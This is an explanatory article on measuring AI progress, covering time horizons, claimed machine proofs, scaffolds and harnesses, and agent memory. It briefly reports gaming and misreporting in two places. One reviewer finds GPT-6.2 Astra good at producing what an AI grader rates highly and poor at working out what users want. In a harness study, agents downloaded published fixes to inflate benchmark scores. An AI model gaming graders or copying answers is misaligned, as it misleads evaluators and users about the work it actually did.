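The horizons in the table up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last one comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's newest tests.

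| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

The recent figures are rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. METR (2026) had already moved to a new set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update with far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, so the last row of the table isn't strictly comparable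 with the others.

The trend is better established than any single figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of all computing. While that share was small, developers could multiply it without spending much more in total, but they can't keep doing so as it grows. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Faisal again reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

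Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows no plateau. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, by the company's own measurement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon in the models METR has tested. At that rate, Epoch's estimate implies a doubling roughly every four months.

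METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the visit.

These trends haven't shown a ceiling near human level. But a time horizon can't show that a model has passed human ability. Human working time only measures how hard a task is, and METR chooses tasks that people can do. A model that completed all of them would have matched people at those tasks, perhaps faster and more cheaply. Testing whether it can go further requires problems that people haven't solved.

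### Mathematics that nobody had done

For a while, exam-style benchmarks were hard enough to test models. During 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. The answers to those problems are already known, but by autumn 2026 developers were reporting results on unsolved problems.

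On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down and reach speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The agents' combined working time was about a century. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

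Outsiders couldn't at first judge OpenAI's claim to have solved Navier-Stokes. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) contrasted OpenAI, which had held a call with reporters, with two mathematicians who had published machine-checkable proofs of related work. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but that they had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the text.

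Human mathematicians were already closing in on this problem, and many expected it to be the next of the seven to be solved, so the result doesn't show that the system is far ahead of them. But if the proof holds up, the system has added to what humanity collectively knows, which meets the most demanding meaning of "human level". It did so by making many attempts as well as by skill. A verifier makes many attempts worthwhile, because one valid proof is enough and the verifier can pick it out from any number of failures.

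The next release suggests that many problems need much less effort. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, which it described as solving or making significant progress on hundreds of open problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so if each group answered one of them, the success rate would be about 9%.

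Many, but not all, of these proofs exist in Lean. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had proved it before. Researchers have called for independent checks of this kind, and until they happen the total is a developer's claim. The same caution applies to a reported Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi, who had not yet examined the proof, mentions that someone obtained it with Anthropic's Claude.

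Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this success came from reinforcement learning, because the company hasn't compared the system with its own base model. The wider pattern suggests that reinforcement learning contributed. Bengio and his co-authors note that by October 2025 developers were using it to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, and that the gains were most striking where answers were easy to verify. Most of these gains came without larger training runs. Training against a verifier would favour subjects with checkable answers, while better imitation of human text would not obviously do so.

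### Half the time is not most of the time

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

Some gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is unavoidable. If an agent had a constant small risk of failing each minute, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be about 93 minutes. The measured figure is much lower, so task length alone can't explain its failures. It must have failed at some fairly short tasks while completing some much longer ones, so users can't easily tell when to trust it.

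Figures from real work are similar. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than March's share for the shorter tasks. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The agents also succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the software that serves models to users (25%).

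Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark and Epoch's index would give a task length 33 times OpenAI's. He finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

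Part of this gap comes from the choice of human baseline. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to a task, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for the full factor of ten, the remaining gap is about threefold. The choice of baseline doesn't explain Naam's point about growth as easily, because a constant difference in speed wouldn't change the doubling time. His point also fits the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon set a record while its 80% horizon hardly moved. So far, models have improved more at sometimes completing long tasks than at reliably completing short ones.

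### Work without an answer key

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and philosophers disagree about what makes an argument good. But the results are independent evidence of a weakness on tasks that give reinforcement learning the least feedback to learn from.

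A checkable goal doesn't guarantee success either. METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entries are scored by training time, so anyone can tell whether an idea has worked, barring cheating. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model started from a version that volunteers had already made very fast and could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

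METR compared this with people, who need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement. It estimated that a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement at a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The agent would achieve more below that budget, and the person would achieve more above it. METR considers the human cost very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. Agents therefore seem to be good at finding cheap improvements but to run out of ideas sooner than people do.

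The newest models may even have widened the gap between solving problems and exercising judgement. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown claimed that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative comments from users. Still, it is the kind of failure one would expect from heavy training against a score that only partly measures what people want.

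### What the sceptics predicted

In spring 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of less than two hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized METR's graph in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the care that went into the tasks but objected to ranking them by how long people take and then rating models at 50% success. They also thought it was absurd to predict, as some people online had, that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take people more than an hour.

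They were right about that prediction. In March 2026, agents at OpenAI, where people had strong reasons to use them well, completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That is far short of most tasks, and the prediction covered messy work of every kind. Their criticism of the graph looks weaker now. Over the following year and a half, the time horizon grew roughly twentyfold, and the share of OpenAI's longer tasks that agents could finish also rose. Human time would be unlikely to track progress this steadily if it were a meaningless measure of difficulty.

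By May 2026, METR's estimate had reached about 16 hours, and Marcus's objections had narrowed. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that 50% success is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that nobody knew whether the curve would continue. It has since continued for at least six months. The mathematical results of that autumn go beyond software, but they are as easy to check, so they don't show that models have become generally capable. His objection about reliability still holds, and Naam's figures support it.

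In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because it relies on contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements; no other agents compete or need coordinating; resources are rarely scarce; and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR's newer results confirm that models do worse when a program can't score the work. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because a company's records of real work also show improvement, though less of it at high reliability.

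The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, another well-known sceptic, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks. He welcomed the change in what METR tests and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. If a sceptic predicts that models will keep failing at such tasks, METR can check that prediction with each new generation.

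Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses, rather than from better language models. If so, time horizons could keep rising even if the models themselves had nearly stopped improving. Researchers could tell only by testing the same model with different software around it.

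## How much does a scaffold add to the model inside it?

A scaffold adds a lot when it removes an obstacle, such as a context window that fills up too early, but it usually adds little when it replaces another competent scaffold. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar games in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. A month later, in a comparison of three popular coding scaffolds, swapping one for another while keeping the model the same changed the results about as much as rerunning the same scaffold.

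### Five ways to use the same model

Many coding agents still use the loop of ReAct, a system from 2023. The model writes some reasoning and an action, and the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to a record. The agent that fixed the login test worked this way, and *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes four current coding scaffolds as loops of the same kind. The loop fails when the record outgrows the context window, or when the model keeps issuing a command that doesn't work. The scaffold built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures.

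In Reflexion, also from 2023, the model receives feedback after a failed attempt and writes a note about what went wrong, which the scaffold adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The method fails when the note is wrong, which is likely if the model misread the task. It can also keep later attempts too close to the first idea. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) found that repeated refinement made a system's answers to visual puzzles less varied and lowered its score.

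A scaffold can instead ask the model the same question many times and select one answer. Self-consistency, another method from 2023, samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, so it fails when that answer is wrong. Better selection methods can pick a correct answer that is in the minority, but none helps when every candidate is wrong.

Several agents can also share a job. A coordinating model receives the whole task and writes instructions for each part. Other copies of the model each work on one part, starting with an empty context window, and the coordinator combines their reports. This suits jobs with independent parts, but it fails when a worker needs a fact the coordinator left out, or when two workers make incompatible choices, such as storing dates in different formats.

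The recursive language model, which Zhang proposed at the end of 2025, is a scaffold for inputs too long for any context window. It keeps the input in a programming session, where the model can write code that splits the input into pieces and calls the model again on each piece. To count the complaints about refunds in 50,000 customer letters, the model might process 500 batches of 100 letters and add up the counts. The method works less well when the answer depends on how distant pieces relate. Finding two contradictory clauses in a contract with 1,000 clauses could take a call for every pair, or 499,500 calls, unless the model finds a way to narrow the search.

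### Why checking matters

All five techniques call the model many times, and each call can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and needs every step to succeed, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Suppose that a checker inspects each step, catches a share c of the errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, the chance of getting a step right becomes

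p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the chance of success per step is 0.99891, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. The checker lets the agent take about nine times as many steps with the same chance of success.

| Checker | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches 50% of errors | 60% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90% |
| Catches 99% of errors | 98% |
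| Catches 90% of errors, but half of the retries fail | 58% |

The last row is probably closer to what happens on hard steps. The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, but a model that has misunderstood a step will often misunderstand it again. Even unlimited retries would raise the 90% figure by less than one percentage point, because retries don't help with errors that the checker misses.

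Software tests are an unusually good way to check an agent's work, which may explain why agents do so well on some very large programming jobs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in spring 2026, describes agents that write a set of tests and then keep changing the program to pass more of them. Bad decisions slow the project but rarely ruin it, because the agent can find and repair the damage. Greenblatt estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the 50% time horizon was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

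He also tried this on two software projects that would take between 3 and 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research task where people had already found most of the easy improvements, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. These are one researcher's estimates, and he kept the details of the tasks private. They are still consistent with the arithmetic, because agents can use tests to find broken functions but not to come up with ideas.

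When there is no test to run, a scaffold may have to use another model call to check answers. Land's system does this for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The system produces up to 29 candidate answers by reasoning in text, with images and in code. Three judges, which are also language models, then each compare the reasoning behind all the candidates and pick a first and second choice. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice 1. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

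The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that the benchmark's organisers had kept private, compared with 54.2% for the best single model at the time. The difference isn't a clean measure of what the scaffold added, because the system combines models from different companies and costs about $39 per puzzle. Land's comparison of judges with a majority vote is more informative, because both chose from the same candidate answers. The judges solved seven more test cases than the vote, for 13% of the system's total cost. On one puzzle all 29 candidates were wrong, so no judge could have picked a correct answer.

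### One model, two scores

The largest recent gain with the model held fixed is on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to that benchmark. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Players score higher by using fewer actions relative to people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

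| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

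The gap ranged from 36 to 81 points across the settings, which is far too large to be chance, even though ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

The harnesses differ in what information the model still has when it chooses its next action. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

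OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

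Neither organisation has published a full breakdown of how much each change contributes. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose by more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that lost reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, presumably accounts for most of that increase.

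ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the same harness, and the change of harness added the other 37.

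99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do, though, because a person playing the games doesn't have to forget their thinking after each move, and the adapter contains no advice about the games. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so the result compares Astra with typical people rather than experts.

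A harness can also raise scores because its designers have built their own solutions into it. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives this as a reason to exclude such harnesses from the official leaderboard, which should not measure the human intelligence that went into a system.

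### Swapping one coding scaffold for another

Published comparisons of coding scaffolds often report large differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two comparisons in which the best and worst scaffolds for the same model or set of models differed by 24 points and 27 points, respectively. Liu and Han doubt that such figures measure the scaffold alone. In the study with the 27-point difference, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Most comparisons also run each pairing of model and scaffold only once, although ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, have differed by up to 6 points.

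Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with many tools, while the third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every harness, and the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

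On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Yet Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

Some pairings of model and harness did show a real effect. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. One model also cost 3 to 4 times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

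Tools can also raise a score without improving the agent's work. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

This comparison doesn't show how much the basic parts of a scaffold add, because all three harnesses already have most of them. Fan and colleagues measured this by building one harness and removing parts of it. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of command-line tasks. With a context window of 32,000 tokens and no way to shorten the record, the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks, because most runs overflowed the window. With any of four methods of shortening the record, it solved between 51% and 58%. The average benefit of shortening the record, over all four models, fell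 from 36 points with the 32,000-token window to 3 points with a 128,000-token window.

Other parts of the scaffold mainly helped the weakest model. A written plan that the model kept up to date raised the smallest Nemotron's score from 13.6% to 25.2%. It slightly lowered the two strongest models' scores but cut their costs by about 30%. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files raised the smallest model's score from 10.2% to 25.2%, while the largest did better with only a command line. But Mistral-Medium-3.5, a strong model in this group, fell from 68.6% to 45.4% on the same benchmark without the tools.

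*Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks, gives mixed support to the idea that stronger models depend less on their harness. On one measure of success, the scores of higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73). When success was measured as the share of tasks with full marks, model score and variation between harnesses were almost unrelated (+0.16). A persistent harness can also make a weak model good value. In *AutoLab* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a version of mini-SWE-agent scored 0.54 at about $0.07 per attempt, and it beat more capable models once cost was taken into account.

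### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) tries to express such gains in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a plain model needs five times the training compute to reach 50%, the gain is 5. The paper estimates that most of the techniques it reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. However, these estimates relied on other people's results and covered fine-tuning for tool use as well as scaffolds. A large gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a similar gain on other tasks.

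By 2025, Greenblatt thought that scaffolding had added extremely little to general-purpose autonomous software engineering, though it had helped in narrower areas, such as writing code for graphics chips. He expected developers to get most of the benefit by giving models a few general tools and training them with reinforcement learning. But he thought scaffolds might start to matter once AI systems wrote many of them. AI systems have since begun to write scaffolds, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that scaffolds built by models scored anywhere from zero to nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3.

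A critic replied that the company Perplexity had partly reproduced OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in about two weeks. Perplexity's version scored about 21% on a difficult exam, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's. That left hardly any time for training, so most of the gain probably came from the scaffold. This example doesn't contradict Greenblatt's claim, which was only about software engineering.

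In 2026 he partly revised his view, arguing in a Redwood Research post that better scaffolds now make a significant difference on tasks large enough to fill at least a third of the model's context window, and that they will matter more for the next generation of models. He didn't think they would transform results on METR's tasks, where he thought the problem was real limits in the models. His view is consistent with the results of Liu and Han, whose tasks were mostly much smaller than the projects he had in mind.

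Zhang goes much further and expects the language models of the near future to be what people now call scaffolds. He thinks current networks are so good that people severely underuse them, and that a clever scaffold can now produce record results without expensive training. He writes that for years most researchers considered such work a losing bet because of Sutton's "bitter lesson".

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that can use ever more computing eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in that knowledge helped at first but later held systems back. Scaffolds offer many examples. Anthropic's engineers wrote a context reset that the next model didn't need, and Land found that detailed reasoning templates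 made his system worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

Sutton's lesson counts against scaffolds that tell the model how to do the task, but much less against those that give the model more attempts, a reliable test or access to its own earlier work. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and sampling 29 answers or calling a model on 500 batches of letters is a kind of search.

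On this view, Greenblatt and Zhang disagree less than their slogans suggest. Zhang still thinks scaling is essential, and wants to train models to use his recursive scaffold. Greenblatt's approach of combining simple tools with heavy training would also produce a model that works best inside particular software. Liu and Han mention a study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points in another. If developers keep training models and scaffolds together, it will be harder to tell how much each adds. Zhang's essay contains no measurements, so the evidence for his larger claim comes from results like Astra's, which so far are mostly due to keeping information the model already had.

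### Is there any limit in principle?

Cotton-Barratt argued that the model inside a scaffold sets no ceiling on what the whole system can do, because a scaffold can contain any program, including an entire AI system of the older, hand-written kind. He called this thought experiment wildly impractical, but used it to reject the idea that each model has a latent potential which an ideal scaffold could unlock but never exceed.

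He is right about the system, but in his extreme case the model does nothing, like a model that passes every chess position to an engine. The thought experiment is more interesting if the scaffold is not allowed to contain the skill and can only divide the work into steps the model can already do. Every computation consists of tiny logical operations that a language model can do, so there is still no ceiling in principle. In practice, a calculation with a billion operations and one error per million would contain about a thousand errors, and ordinary software would do it faster and without mistakes.

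To write a scaffold for a task, someone also has to know the steps. People can write down a procedure for long division, but nobody has one for choosing a research question that deserves a year's work. A scaffold can prompt a model to list ten questions and criticise each one, but the result still depends on the model's judgement.

Cotton-Barratt considered how much better scaffolding helps to be an open empirical question. So far, general-purpose scaffolds haven't closed the gap between weak and strong models. The smallest model that Fan and colleagues tested scored at most 26.4% on SWE-bench Verified across 22 set-ups, while the largest reached 69.4%. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores ranged over 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and over 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

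A model can also write the missing program itself. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, a model of how the guards moved and a script that compared its predictions with the game. PRO-LONG ran these programs, but Astra had to work out the rules and write the code. A weaker model in the same harness could also run its own code, but might not know what program to write.

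## Can memory make up for a model that stops learning after training?

Stored text helps an agent most when its next task closely resembles an earlier one. In a careful test from 2026, the best agent achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement by using its earlier experience. In another test, research agents that kept their earlier work started faster, but most finished no better than agents that began without it. Changing a model's weights could in principle teach it more, but doing so tends to damage what the model already knows.

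### A worker who forgets every night

A model with fixed weights does not improve from one job to the next. Patel thinks this matters more than any lack of raw intelligence. In an essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he said he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs, and they did not get better. His human editors became extremely good, mostly by noticing small things and adjusting.

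He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student plays once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. If much of a job can't be learned from notes either, fixed weights limit how well any agent can do it.

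Seth Herd makes a similar comparison in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. People with dense anterograde amnesia keep their old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but even data entry has common errors and odd cases that an ordinary worker learns to recognise. Herd also suggests that METR's tasks may need little memory, in which case rising time horizons would not reveal this ceiling.

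Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". That diagnosis is more worrying, because a model that draws narrow lessons from its experience won't gain much from remembering more of it.

In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt argued that people probably learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He thought that fairly simple fine-tuning would fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that other weaknesses held agents back more in most useful work. At the time, agents couldn't match a software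 engineer given three hours. They have since become much better at long tasks, so memory is more likely to be the bottleneck now than it was then.

Patel expects the capability ceiling to rise abruptly once someone solves the problem of learning after training. Copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learn, which no group of people can do. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

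### Where an agent can keep its experience

| Kind of memory | Contents | Who decides what to keep | How it reaches the model | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The full record of the work so far | Nobody, until the window is full | The model reads all of it at every step | It gets expensive, runs out of room, and recent events can crowd out older ones |
| Notes | Short text about facts and decisions | The model | The scaffold puts the notes in the prompt | The notes omit something important or go out of date |
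| Retrieval | A database of past episodes | Usually the scaffold, by a fixed rule | A search finds episodes that resemble the current task | The search misses the right episode or returns a misleading one |
| Distilled strategies | General lessons from past attempts | A model that reviews the attempts | The scaffold loads all of them or searches for relevant ones | The lesson is wrong, or too broad |
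| Changed weights | Nothing readable, only different numbers | The developer or an automatic training process | It affects every output without any search | New training damages old abilities |

A model can learn well from its context window during a session. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs himself and showed it his versions. Its later suggestions were good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Even within a session, he found Claude Code often undid an optimization they had worked hard on, because compaction had dropped the reason for it.

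A different weakness of retrieval is that the agent may not know what to look for. Suppose the coding agent from the Redis example had stored the whole session in a database. If the next failure produces the message "connection refused", a search for similar text may not find a record that describes a missing database program, even though that record contains the answer.

Two methods from 2025 are meant to store something more general than facts or old sessions. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a playbook, a growing list of short pieces of advice. After each task, a model reviews what happened and adds or corrects individual entries, because rewriting the whole playbook each time tends to reduce it to a vague summary. ReasoningBank has a model judge whether each attempt succeeded, then turns both successes and failures into strategies that the agent can search for later. For example,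 a failed purchase on a shopping site might become the advice to check the filters before concluding that a product is missing.

Both methods depend on the review being right. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. A test result or a user's correction is better evidence for a lesson than the agent's own reflection. ReasoningBank's judge is itself a language model, so if it mistakes a failure for a success, the agent will learn to repeat the mistake.

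### Why changing the weights is hard

Training a network on something new can make it abruptly lose what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why training on a new example can undo earlier learning. Suppose the network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. A developer then trains it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, w₂ doesn't affect the output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gives the correct output for the new input, but outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would be correct for both, but training on the new example alone doesn't change w₂.

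An article by IBM describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which gives the small network the weights 3 and −1. Regularization resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Here it would stop w₁ between 1 and 3, so the network would forget less but also learn less. The last remedy adds capacity, such as a third weight that only the new task uses.

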